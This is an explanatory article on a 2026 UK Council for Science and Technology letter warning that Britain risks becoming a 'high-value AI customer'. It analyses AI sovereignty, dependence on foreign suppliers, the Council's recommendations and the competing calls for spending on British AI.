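# The warning that Britain risks becoming a "high-value AI customer"

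## Who warned the AI minister, and what about

In July 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British Prime Minister and Cabinet, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for artificial intelligence (AI). The Council warned him that without "deliberate and urgent action" Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer", a country that spends heavily on AI but has little say over the technology or its uses. The government published the letter on 19 October 2026. Koopman (2026) reported it the same day in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'*, an article for the London business newspaper City AM.

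The Council recommends a national AI sovereignty plan. People use "sovereignty" loosely in this debate, and the Council gives it a fairly modest meaning. EconoTimes' *Council for Science and Technology Urges UK AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026) paraphrases it as having enough influence over how AI is made and used to meet national goals, capture economic and public value, and stay resilient under pressure. Such a country can still import most of its AI. The Council wants Britain to develop selected capabilities at home while keeping "trusted access" to the leading models, meaning dependable use of foreign systems. Its four recommendations range from mapping what the country already has to trying out British models in public services.

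Narayan received the warning, but City AM's headline omits "was" before "warned", so a quick reader could think he gave it. The mistake is easy to make because ministers had been saying much the same thing for months. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said in April that Britain must take more control of AI or live at the "mercy and whim" of a future shaped elsewhere, according to Kaye in *Britain must shape AI future*. In March, Hersey (2026) had already judged in *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* that ministers now talked more about sovereignty than about safety. The Council wrote to ask for a plan from a government that broadly shared its worry.

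The other misunderstanding is that the Council simply asked for more money for start-ups. Koopman opens by saying that Britain will become a customer unless ministers "urgently invest in domestic firms", and a reader who stopped there could get that impression. Koopman later reports the rest of the advice, including the Council's view that ministers must work out where dependence on foreign suppliers is acceptable, which is partly a question of what not to fund. *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan* (Daws, 2026) leads with the call for a plan instead. The plan's name is also confusing, because SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* covers a different one, the £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan of June 2026, which deals with chips and related equipment.

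### The Council and the weight of its advice

The Council for Science and Technology dates from 1993 and, according to its *About us* page, has 19 members. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, currently Dame Angela McLean, always co-chairs it with someone from outside government. In March 2026 the Council's *Membership* page listed that second chair as Lord Browne of Madingley, a former head of BP. Recruitment for his post was under way when the letter went out. The Council for Science and Technology's (2026) notice for the post gave an application deadline of 29 June, and interviews were expected to run until mid-September.

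The Prime Minister appoints most of the other members, and the presidents of four national academies, including the Royal Society, sit automatically. Several members have worked in computing. Sir Nigel Shadbolt, an Oxford computer scientist, co-founded the Open Data Institute, Nick McKeown teaches computer science at Stanford, and Priya Lakhani runs the education technology company CENTURY-Tech. *Professor Sarah Sharples appointed to the Council for Science and Technology* (2026) announced the newest member, a former chief scientist at the Department for Transport. There are also three investors: Saul Klein of Phoenix Court, Avid Larizadeh Duggan of a Canadian pension fund's venture arm, and Browne, who advises the investment firm General Atlantic. The investors are well placed to know why young companies struggle or leave, but their industry also tends to benefit when governments back technology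 companies. The Council requires every member to declare such interests.

The Council has no budget to hand out and no power to compel anyone, so ministers can ignore its advice. Under the terms on its *Our governance* page, members regularly meet the Prime Minister, cabinet ministers and senior officials, choose their own subjects and may turn down a government request if they think other work is more valuable. A Treasury director general attends as an observer. The Council's influence seems to vary, judging by the Council for Science and Technology's *meeting minutes, December 2025* (2026). Members welcomed government action on some of their advice about preventing ill health, particularly obesity, but were still arranging to chase officials on climate adaptation, the subject of a letter to the Prime Minister that October.

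At the same December meeting, which preceded the AI letter, members discussed which technologies Britain might lead in. They named photonics (using light rather than electric current to carry and process information), advanced materials, and AI that runs inside machines and devices instead of in distant data centres. They also discussed how to keep the value of British science in Britain and what draws companies abroad. Five months before the meeting, in *Building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025), the Council had sent ministers six recommendations on designing AI chips.

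The government published the chip advice in August 2025, the month after receiving it, but took three months, over the summer, to publish the 2026 letter. In that time Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology ceased to exist. Narayan kept the AI brief and gained a place at cabinet meetings, as Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet* reported. By September Narayan (2026) was writing to Parliament as Minister of State in the Cabinet Office.

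### The AI stack, and who supplies Britain

An AI service depends on seven layers, which people in the industry call the AI stack: energy, chips, data centres and cloud, models, data, applications and skills. If a hospital in Leeds paid for a service that turns doctors' notes into discharge letters, for example, every letter would draw on all seven.

Energy is the most British of the layers, though the French state company EDF runs the country's working nuclear power stations. The computers need a great deal of electricity, day and night, and the difficulty is cost and delay. Computer Weekly reports that the trade body UKAI lists high energy prices, a constrained grid and a complex planning system as problems. UKAI thinks the pressure makes British firms inventive. It may, but a company can also put its data centre in a country with cheaper power.

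AI relies on specialised chips to do its arithmetic. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Britain has no factory that can make chips of this class, but it is strong in design, above all at Arm in Cambridge, whose processor designs are used in almost every smartphone. The Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm in 2016 and Graphcore, a Bristol firm that had set out to compete with Nvidia, in 2024. Narayan has cited Arm as a cautionary example of value leaving the country, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office*.

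**Data centres and cloud.** The hospital's supplier rents such chips by the hour, usually from a cloud company that keeps many thousands of them in data centres. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, with Google a distant third. All three are American. Five companies control 70 per cent of the world's compute (the processing power used to train and run AI), up from about 60 per cent a year earlier, according to figures Kaye reported alongside Kendall's speech.

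Britain has some compute of its own. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, opened in 2025, though it runs on Nvidia chips. The one-year review of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* counts five AI Growth Zones, areas where the government speeds up planning and power connections for data centres. But locating data centres in Britain gives the country only limited control over them. Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell "sovereign" packages to governments. According to Chang's (2026) summary, *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, researchers at Stanford University concluded that these packages give a country more control over where its data sits and which laws apply, but not over the underlying technology.

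The model is the trained program that reads the notes and writes the letter. The most capable general models at any given time are called frontier models, and American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the ones that British organisations buy. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned it since 2014. Britain's most unusual asset here is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). That is real influence for a country with no frontier developer of its own, although it depends on developers continuing to give the institute access. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, has proposed an open-source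 British model, and the Council suggested that ministers consider it.

**Data.** Models learn from data, and the Leeds service also needs the patient's own record. Britain has a lot of data. The National Health Service (NHS) holds records on most of the population, and the government is setting up a National Data Library to make public data easier to use. But if an American company stores the data, US authorities can demand it with a legal order under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US statute that applies to companies under US jurisdiction wherever in the world they keep their data. Civo, a British cloud provider, stresses this danger in a report that the House of Lords Library quotes, though it competes with the American firms and so has a reason to do so. The Library also quotes an account of a French Senate hearing in June 2025, where a senator asked Microsoft France's legal director, under oath,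 whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, and he said he could not.

The **application** is the product on the doctor's screen. British companies do better here because a firm can build a good application on somebody else's model. Synthesia, which generates video presenters, started in London, and Wayve, which develops software for self-driving cars, started in Cambridge. MPs argue about an American supplier, Palantir, which provides data software to the NHS. In a Commons debate on 10 March 2026, the MP Chi Onwurah objected to the political views of its chairman, Peter Thiel. Computer Weekly reported that she then wrote to Narayan to ask about the government's plans for technological self-reliance.

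Britain needs skilled people to design and install these systems and to notice when a discharge letter is wrong. British universities train many of them. This talent gives global companies a reason to keep laboratories in the country, the Council's members said in December, but those companies own what the laboratories produce.

### What it means to be a customer

For its money, the Leeds hospital gets the use of a system as good as any in the world, perhaps on the day of release, and nobody in Britain had to pay up front for the research or bear the risk that it would fail. The government finds this attractive. Leong, who speaks for the government in the Lords, wrote in a letter to Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, that no country can fully replicate the supply chain behind modern AI and that Britain needs the most capable models to avoid losing out economically.

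The hospital does not control its supply. The supplier can withdraw the model, and the supplier's government can in effect do the same. This was a current worry in the month the Council wrote. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, took Washington's restrictions on Anthropic as evidence that Britain cannot rely on its allies. The hospital can negotiate over price and data, but it does not otherwise set the terms. It has no part in the design, so if the model handles British drug names badly or refuses certain medical questions, staff can only complain and wait. The profit goes to the owners abroad, where it helps pay for the next model. "High-value" describes what Britain is worth to the seller, which lets it bargain over price but gives it no say in what the seller builds.

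Public spending can increase Britain's dependence on foreign AI companies as easily as reduce it. In *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, researchers at ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, put the government's commitments to AI sovereignty at £2 billion and asked whether the result was sovereignty or "managed dependence". They worried that investment in computers and partnerships would provide only temporary access if hospitals and ministries kept buying from established foreign companies. The same group had asked in *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) whether current policy would let Britain influence the systems shaping its future, and answered "not yet".

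According to Chambers' *What is sovereign AI*, Narayan defines sovereignty as having enough "strategic leverage" to guarantee continuing access to critical inputs. Opinion splits roughly four ways on how a country of Britain's size can get such leverage.

The Council would build a few chosen capabilities at home and secure trusted access to the rest. This is close to the government's stated aim, in *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, of backing a few things Britain does so well that others cannot exclude it. A group of technology executives wants far more money for British AI, and asked for £20 billion in an open letter covered by Woollacott (2026) in *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. Some would have Britain be a good customer, buying the best foreign AI on the best terms it can get. They can cite the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty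 in the Age of AI*, which counts failure to use the best systems among the greatest threats to sovereignty. Others would pool money, compute and talent with the "middle powers", countries other than the United States and China with substantial AI, industrial or diplomatic weight, to build or bargain for what none of them could get alone.

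## What the Council recommended: build some AI at home, secure access to the rest

The Council wants ministers to decide which parts of AI technology Britain should be able to make for itself and which it can safely buy, and then act on that decision. According to the letter, which Koopman quotes, ministers need to know "where national capability matters, where dependence is acceptable", and where Britain has "a credible opportunity to lead".

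A technology can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. National capability matters if Britain would suffer badly from losing the technology, or from having no say in its design. Dependence is acceptable if the supply is secure or a substitute is readily available. Those two questions are about risk, while the question of whether Britain could lead is about opportunity, and the answer may be yes even for something the country could safely import. Synthesia's video presenters, for example, are a British success, but hospitals don't depend on them. Ministers who apply the test will also find technologies that Britain badly needs but has little prospect of making well, and the test will not help them much in deciding what to do about those.

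### The four recommendations

The plan would begin with a map, which EconoTimes describes as an overview of the country's AI ecosystem, presumably including companies, researchers and data. Koopman writes of mapping infrastructure, which suggests mainly computers and data centres. The wider map would be more useful, because the government already knows where its own supercomputers are but may well not know what the Leeds hospital's discharge letters depend on. The hospital may not know either. It buys from a supplier, which may rent a model from a second company through a third company's cloud, and any of them can change its arrangements without telling the doctors.

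Officials would have to question suppliers to trace such chains, and some suppliers would treat the answers as commercial secrets. Neither account of the letter names a department to do this or mentions any duty on companies to reply. Officials could use the Tony Blair Institute's published framework for assessing a country's position across the AI stack. They would also have to keep updating the map as control of the world's compute grew more concentrated.

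The Council also wants one official to coordinate. Koopman describes the job as coordinating investment decisions, which might include deciding which chip company gets a grant. EconoTimes describes it much more broadly, as clearer governance and coordination to guide decisions about AI capability. An official with that broader job would also take an interest in what the NHS buys, because purchases can create dependence faster than grants reduce it.

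Others had made the same diagnosis. ai@cam argued in 2025 that the problem was unconnected policies more than missing tools. In a briefing for a debate on technology and national sovereignty on 23 July 2026, the House of Lords Library noted calls for a more structured approach across government. Responsibility for AI is spread across several departments. Data centres need electricity, so when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, it announced an AI Energy Council co-chaired by the cabinet ministers for technology and energy. The use of AI in hospitals and the armed forces involves two more departments. A coordinator without the rank or budget to overrule these departments would have little power, and the press accounts of the letter mention neither.

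The third recommendation will take the longest to produce results. Koopman lists skills, research and access to data. EconoTimes lists skills, data and public trust, and says the aim is to support domestic capability over time. The work would fall to universities, research funders and whoever holds public data. Much of it continues work the government was already doing, such as the National Data Library.

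Of the industrial inputs listed, public trust may be the most important for health data. NHS England closed care.data, its scheme to pool patients' GP records, in 2016 after patients and doctors objected to the way it handled consent, even though the records existed and the technology worked well enough. A country that wants to train models on its patients' data has to win their confidence, which it can lose quickly.

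This is also the recommendation that ministers could most easily claim to have met, because any government can point to some spending on skills. The Council has been more specific on narrower subjects. According to the Council for Science and Technology's summary, its 2025 advice on AI chips dealt separately with training for chip designers, finance for the industry, and access to the infrastructure and technology that designers need. Neither EconoTimes's list of the steps in the 2026 letter nor Koopman's account of the recommendations includes a budget, a timetable or criteria for choosing between technologies.

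Last, ministers would test British models in public services, including healthcare and national security, while keeping access to the leading foreign ones. The Council suggests giving these trials time on national supercomputers and considering the Turing Institute's proposed open-source model for them. The computer time would be a subsidy in kind, because a young company could use a public machine instead of renting chips by the hour. The company could also test its model in a real hospital with real patient notes, which are harder to buy access to than chips.

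In the trial at Leeds, the British and American models might both draft every discharge letter for three months. Doctors would correct the drafts without knowing which model wrote them, and the hospital would count the errors and the minutes spent on corrections. If the American model were far better, the hospital would keep it, and the country would have learned this at modest cost. If the gap were small, the hospital might buy the British model or at least keep it in reserve.

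The hope behind such trials is that the state will become an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders help a young firm grow. ai@cam had wanted the government to play this part. The original AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 also told ministers to "invest in becoming a great customer", which it said would take "real leadership and radical change", especially in procurement. Eighteen months later the Council used "customer" as a warning. The two uses are compatible, because a hospital helps to build a British industry when it buys from a British start-up, but not when it renews an American subscription.

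Public bodies can run trials for years without buying anything, and a start-up whose model is popular in six hospitals will still run out of money without a contract. Somebody would have to decide how good a British model must be before the NHS pays for it, and what counts as "British". A London company with American owners might qualify, and so might one that had adapted a foreign model to British medical notes. A strict definition would leave few models to test, while a loose one would let in companies that are run from abroad and send their profits there.

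### Three cases

Three examples show how ministers might apply the test. The verdicts are illustrations and not the Council's own.

The first example is a **general frontier model**, which can draft letters, write software and answer questions on almost anything. Losing access would hurt Britain more each year as more services came to rely on it. Britain has a poor chance of leading in these models, because the American companies have far more compute and revenue and are still improving theirs. It will therefore have to depend on foreign models and try to secure good terms. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (2026), from the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, similarly concludes that Australia cannot build its way to self-sufficiency and should use its bargaining assets to secure access to frontier models through lasting institutions. The paper presents "managed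 dependence" as a goal, whereas ai@cam's researchers had raised it as a worry about British policy.

The illustrative verdict is that Britain should depend on foreign AI, with conditions. It would negotiate for trusted access, keep a fallback (a second model or supplier that can take over if the first disappears), and retain the expertise to judge what it is buying. That expertise is less secure than it looks. *Locked in* (2026), an article from the centre-left think tank IPPR, reports that the United States has asked laboratories to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. The verdict might change with the use. A local council that drafts its newsletters with a foreign model can cope with losing it for a month, but an intelligence agency may not want to depend on one at all.

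Britain has no credible chance of leading in **chip manufacture**. An introduction to the Oxford Semiconductor Conference's 2025 papers describes an industry that requires extremely complex engineering and massive capital, with narrow chokepoints in its supply chain and production concentrated in a few places. A factory for the most advanced chips costs many times the £1.1 billion of the government's entire AI Hardware Plan. It would also need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, so a British factory would still depend on a foreign supplier.

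Britain's dependence on imported chips is a serious risk, since a war over Taiwan would cut off much of the world's supply, but no affordable British policy would remove it. Ministers can only reduce the risk by buying from more than one country where they can and by holding some spare equipment. Chips that Britain has already bought would keep working if the supplier stopped selling, whereas a model that a hospital rents over the internet can be cut off the same afternoon. An interruption in chip supply would therefore delay new data centres before it affected services already running, such as the drafting of hospital discharge letters.

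So the illustrative conclusion is that Britain should import chips and compete in designing them. The Council for Science and Technology has already argued for competing in design. In a 2025 news story, it presented Britain as uniquely placed to build an AI chip design industry, given the right investment and skills. Chip designers need far less capital than manufacturers, and Arm has shown that a British firm can become a leading designer, though its profits now go to Japanese owners.

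The **diagnostic model** is the strongest candidate for building at home. Suppose a British company trains a model to spot early lung cancer on chest scans, using images and later diagnoses from the NHS. The computing would cost a small fraction of what a frontier model needs. The data is harder to get, but Britain has many years of linked records in a single health service, which few countries can match. If the service failed, radiologists would go back to reading every scan themselves and waiting lists would grow, though the disruption would be less severe than losing a frontier model. A model tested on British patients should also be easier to trust with them than one that learned from a different population.

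Here the verdict would be to build, on two conditions. The first is that Britain keeps a share of the result. If the NHS licensed the scans cheaply to an American company, British hospitals could end up paying full price for a product made possible by their own patients' scans. The second depends on how fast general models improve. A frontier model may in time read scans as well as the specialist one, and then Britain's lasting advantage would be the data and the ability to check any model against it. Ministers might do better to invest in those first and treat the model as replaceable.

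### The government's version: fewer dependencies, more leverage

Ministers were already moving towards a selective policy before the Council made its recommendations. In October 2025 an MP asked what the government had done to strengthen Britain's "asymmetric position in sovereign AI capability", a phrase from that year's National Security Strategy. In a written answer reproduced by the website Parallel Parliament, Narayan said the government wanted Britain to lead the world in priority areas where it had "a strategic edge".

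Liz Kendall gave the fullest statement of this policy in her speech of 28 April 2026. She defined sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience" in national priorities, and said Britain would still use the best technology and welcome foreign investment because its public services and economy demanded both. This much matches the Council's position. But in the government's published text, Kendall added that a country that wants leverage has to be "a keystone in the global tech architecture", a partner that others cannot do without. She drew two policy changes from this: backing more British AI companies, especially where the country has real strengths, and working more closely with other countries, particularly middle powers.

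Britain gains leverage by supplying something that others cannot get elsewhere, because an American company or the American government that needs it will hesitate before cutting Britain off. A minister looking for leverage would therefore rank the three cases differently from one who wanted resilience. The lung cancer model would help the NHS, but the threat of losing it would not worry anyone in Washington. Chip design offers far more leverage in theory, because so many of the world's devices contain Arm's designs. To use it, though, a British government would have to be willing to stop Arm selling to its customers, which would damage the company and anger its Japanese owner. Ministers may hesitate to make a threat that would do Britain so much harm if carried out. Even without a threat, the leverage could still give other governments a reason to include Britain in their discussions.

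Chi Onwurah, the MP who opened the Commons debate on technology sovereignty in March, wanted something more definite. Onwurah (2026) wrote to Narayan on 31 March that his speech had addressed some of her questions and later answers to parliamentary questions had partly dealt with others. She then listed the questions she still wanted clarified, beginning with the power of big technology companies and democratic accountability. Narayan (2026) replied on 15 April that sovereignty was "complex and multifaceted" and that his department and the wider government had set out their approach "in various settings". He offered her a further discussion.

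He was right that the policy had been explained in various settings, but this made it hard to follow. An MP who had led a debate on the subject was still piecing it together from a speech, some written answers and her own correspondence. Kendall's speech two weeks later made the policy clearer, but a hospital cannot work out from a speech what it may buy. The Council's request in July for a single plan makes most sense against this background.

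### Two suppliers and a rehearsal

The Council recommended keeping access to foreign models, but the press accounts don't include any explanation of how a hospital or ministry should protect itself if that access failed. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), the Alan Turing Institute's security centre, offered an answer in a roadmap on 18 November 2026, a month after the letter came out. CETaS calls its approach "resilience through optionality", meaning that a country is safer with several workable choices than with one supplier, however good, and that it need not own every choice. In practice, that means having two suppliers and rehearsing the switch from one to the other.

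Rehearsing the switch is less obvious than holding a spare contract, but probably more valuable. The Leeds hospital could sign a contract for a second model and still struggle to use it. Its instructions to the first model may produce worse letters from the second, its record system may connect to only one of them, and its doctors will have learned which mistakes to look for in the drafts they are used to. Someone would also have to check again that the letters were safe to send. If the hospital ran on its second supplier for a day every few months, it would discover these problems before an emergency forced it to switch.

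The suppliers also need to be independent enough that one failure wouldn't stop both. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so an order from Washington could stop both, and an outage in a shared cloud would take down every model running in it. A better second choice might be an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with enough compute can run it without the maker's permission. If the hospital ran one on computers in Britain, nobody abroad could withdraw it, and a somewhat weaker model might be good enough for a few weeks. The Turing Institute has proposed a British model of roughly this kind, so it is not entirely impartial.

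To keep its options open, the hospital would pay for two contracts, two sets of safety checks and the staff time for rehearsals, and it might lose a discount for buying everything from one company. Those costs are justified for discharge letters but not for a newsletter, so somebody has to list the services that matter enough. CETaS's rule and the Council's map therefore have to be used together, because officials cannot apply the rule until they know what each service depends on.

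### Whether the test excludes anything

A familiar weakness of selective policies is that ministers promise to back only a few things, don't say how they will choose, and end up backing a little of everything. IPPR complains that governments are investing billions in sovereignty with limited clarity about how much control they can achieve. A critic could call the Council's recommendation similarly unclear, because almost any industry can argue that national capability matters there and that Britain has a credible opportunity to lead.

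The record so far partly supports the critic. Public Sector Executive (2026), a trade magazine, reported that Kendall thought Britain could be indispensable in frontier research, high-growth companies, skills, compute and digital infrastructure, which together make up most of an AI industry. Besides chip design, the Council for Science and Technology has advised the Prime Minister on how Britain could achieve global leadership in photonics, and in December its members added AI that runs inside devices. Each of these may be worth backing, and the Council's members know more about them than most people. But advisers who mostly write to ministers about opportunities will recommend many of them over the years. They have less reason to name the British industries that deserve no help, and ministers have even less reason to publish that advice.

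In the Council's defence, it asked for a plan and did not claim to have written one. Officials can hardly set thresholds before they have the map, and perhaps unelected scientists and investors should not decide which industries lose. But the people who write the plan will still face the same difficulty.

CETaS's rule allows a better reply because it gives officials a way to check whether dependence is acceptable. A service can keep buying from abroad if it has two suppliers that can fail independently and has recently switched between them without harm. If the Leeds hospital passed, security would not justify spending public money on a British discharge-letter model. A company that wanted the money would have to argue from jobs or profits and compete with every other industry that does so, and officials who applied the rule honestly would turn many applicants away.

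It does not, however, help answer where Britain could credibly lead, and on that question much of the objection still stands. The Council's own proposal for trials is the closest thing to a check. Trying a British model and a foreign one on the same work in the same hospital would give ministers better evidence than a strategy document can. But a trial could rule something out only if the coordinating official published the pass mark before it began and had the authority to stop funding a British model that missed it.

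## The case for spending heavily on British AI

On 28 September 2026, three weeks before the Council's letter became public, a group of technology executives made a much more expensive request in an open letter to Andy Burnham and Kanishka Narayan, asking the government for more than £20 billion for British AI. Koopman (2026), in *'Resilience or reliance'*, names senior figures from BT, Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE, Kainos and Sopra Steria among the signatories, and Woollacott adds PA Consulting. Cosine, a British company that makes AI models for writing software, coordinated the letter.

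The executives want ministers to treat AI as "strategic national infrastructure". They argue that countries without compute, models and a good way of buying them risk depending on decisions and operating conditions "determined elsewhere". The money would pay for computers, power, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and strategic industries. It would also back British models in cyber security, defence, science and public services. Other requests, such as changes to planning law and a fast-track procurement route for urgent national priorities, would cost the Treasury little. The group gave ministers 90 days to publish a Sovereign AI Capability Plan, and asked for a ten-year strategy with cross-party support so that companies could invest with more certainty.

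The £20 billion would be spread over five years and, according to Woollacott, would come through public investment, procurement guarantees and co-investment. If the NHS guaranteed to buy £100 million of British AI in place of foreign AI at the same price, the guarantee could count towards the total and cost taxpayers nothing extra. Co-investment would add private money to the state's. The cost to the Treasury might therefore be well below £4 billion a year, but the press reports don't give the split between the three sources. They also don't give any calculation behind the total, so it is unclear whether £20 billion is a careful estimate or a starting point for negotiation.

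Twenty billion pounds is a large sum by British standards. The government's planned national AI supercomputer will cost £750 million, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, so £20 billion would buy 26 of them. The sum is also ten times the existing commitments to AI sovereignty counted by ai@cam's researchers.

### Three more warnings

UKAI, the trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, asked for something closer to the Council's plan. In late October it urged the Chancellor, John Healey, to put substantial funding into a national sovereign AI strategy. *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* (Koopman, 2026) reports that UKAI's chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the government's existing plans and funds but complained that "nothing joins them together". Without a strategy, he said, Britain could become a "vassal state" of the countries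 that control AI infrastructure. The Treasury had announced more than £600 million of AI investment only days before, so his complaint was mainly about poor coordination. *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (Woollacott, 2026) also quotes Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point, who called piecemeal funding "tactical at best" and wanted the strategy written into the defence budget.

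UKAI pointed to a recent Google Cloud outage that disrupted banks, businesses and courts. The outage shows how much of the country relies on a few suppliers, but it is weaker evidence for buying British, because a British cloud can fail too. A court would probably have coped better with two foreign suppliers than with one British one.

Mike Bracken founded the Government Digital Service and led the creation of GOV.UK, the government's website. In September he warned that organisations were becoming "dangerously dependent" on a handful of foreign technology companies. *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI* (Koopman, 2026) quotes him as saying that institutions usually lose sovereignty "one reasonable decision at a time" rather than in a crisis. The Leeds hospital might choose the best discharge-letter service on the market, then buy a booking assistant from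 the same company because the two work well together. After five years, its staff might be unable to handle the paperwork any other way, even though each purchase had been sensible.

Koopman sets Bracken's warning beside figures from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). In June, 35 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees used AI, up from about 12 per cent in 2023. Of those businesses, 45 per cent relied on free software, 43 per cent bought external or ready-made software, and only 12 per cent developed their own. Dependence on suppliers is spreading fast. The figures don't show how many of those suppliers are foreign, since ready-made software includes products from British companies such as Synthesia.

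George Williamson took over the Alan Turing Institute in 2026, after running the government unit that builds equipment for Britain's spy agencies. He told the Guardian that Britain shouldn't depend solely on systems it can't inspect or control, or that could be "restricted or even switched off". The US government had temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June, and Williamson thought commercial pressures could also interrupt supply. He named defence, national security, critical infrastructure and healthcare as the areas where this matters.

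He said the institute can't match the big laboratories' budgets but could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups to use. He did not ask for a British rival to OpenAI. According to Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, he thought Britain could still be ambitious without imitating the big laboratories.

The case for committing money early is stronger than any one of these warnings suggests. Britain cannot build computing capacity during an emergency. The supercomputer that ministers announced in June 2026 will not go live until 2030. Customers will not pay for capacity in advance either. If the Leeds hospital chose a slightly worse British model to help keep a British supplier in business, it alone would have to put up with the worse model, but every other hospital would share the benefit. So each hospital sensibly buys the best product for itself.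 That leaves the country without a fallback that all of them would want in a crisis, which is much the same reason that governments pay for flood defences.

### Security, economics and democracy

Advocates usually move between security, economics and democracy without pausing, but the three concerns call for different spending.

The **security** argument is that if Britain rents its AI from abroad, a foreign company or government can cut it off. In the words of a guest article from the University of Bristol, "someone else holds the off switch". This justifies paying for computers on British soil, models that can run on them without anyone's permission, and staff who have practised switching to them. The models need not be British. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey would protect the country from a "foreign kill switch" by running frontier AI locally, and they think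 building a frontier model in Britain is an impossible task. Foreign developers would have to agree to this, and they could still withhold the next version, but a hospital could keep using its existing model while it looked for another.

Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also focuses on access. In remarks published by the University of Oxford, he said the question for Parliament was whether Britain has "reliable, sovereign access" to the frontier of AI. A British laboratory could provide that access, but would probably be the most expensive way to get it.

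The **economic** argument is that dependence costs Britain money even if the supply never fails, because the profits and many of the best jobs go abroad. Flagg asked in the spring whether British firms were getting "real routes to revenue, reference customers and scale", as City AM's *UK AI plans fall short without backing home firms, warns UKAI* reported. A reference customer is one that a young company can cite when it approaches other buyers. For example, a hospital in Toronto will wonder why it should buy a start-up's product if the NHS never has.

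Ownership matters to the economic argument in a way that it does not to the security argument. Pasquali (2026), in *Britain has an AI minister*, defines sovereign AI as "fully owned, not rented or borrowed", and an owner does keep the profits. But the economic argument is harder to make for the largest items in the executives' letter. Much of the budget for a new AI data centre goes on chips, and most of that money would go to Nvidia. The data centre also employs few people once it is built.

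Public procurement fits the argument better. UKTN's opinion piece *The UK's AI future depends on more than compute* (2026) puts the value of British government contracts held by large American technology companies at an estimated £8 billion. Moving a tenth of that to British suppliers would bring them £800 million of orders without increasing the budget, provided their products were as good and cost no more. Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) summarises a recommendation that public bodies, particularly the NHS, assess whether each AI purchase builds British capability or reinforces dependence.

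There is some evidence that start-ups need computing too. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the government's Sovereign AI fund received more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. Isambard-AI has 5,448 such chips and would have to run day and night for about 17 months to supply that many hours. But the applicants were asking for subsidised time, and would surely have asked for less at the market price.

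The **democratic** argument concerns who makes a model's rules, such as which medical questions it will refuse. At present, an American company usually makes them. In a letter published in July, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2026) told Burnham that he had inherited an economy "quietly wired to serve" a few dominant American technology firms. It asked him to curb their power and blamed them for problems that included large potential tax losses.

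This worry does not lead naturally to subsidies. A British company that wrote the same rules in private would be no more answerable to patients, although Parliament and the courts could reach it more easily. Democratic control requires regulators with enough staff to investigate, competition officials who can stop suppliers locking customers in, and open models that outsiders can inspect. The Bennett School's recommendations include competition policy and open-source development. These measures cost millions or tens of millions, and a government could pay for them without backing any British AI company.

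### What the advocates sell

Cosine sells the kind of model that its letter asks the state to support. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (June 2026) announces a coalition to design what the company calls Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. The partners include the Alan Turing Institute, as well as BT, Leonardo and Telefónica Tech, which all supplied signatories for the September letter. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* describes the partners' commitments as memoranda, not contracts, so a public order would matter a great deal to a company that had raised just $8 million. According to IT Brief UK, the state has already awarded Cosine 500,000 GPU hours, or about four days' work for the whole of Isambard-AI.

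The other signatories could gain as well. HPE built Isambard-AI and might hope to build its successors. Kainos, Sopra Steria and PA Consulting all do technology work for public bodies, and BT sells networks. Several signatories have foreign parents or head offices, so a programme to make Britain less dependent on foreign companies could end up paying some of them. HPE is American, Leonardo is Italian, Sopra Steria is French, and Telefónica Tech belongs to a Spanish group.

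Bracken and Williamson have smaller interests. Bracken later co-founded Public Digital, a consultancy that advises governments on running their own technology. Williamson's institute gets most of its money from the government and would build the models he recommends.

Foreign suppliers also lobby, with far more money. Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for the government, has joined Anthropic. Darling (2026) complained in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* that British start-ups would now have to compete against the country's best-connected AI lobbyist, who was supposed to champion them.

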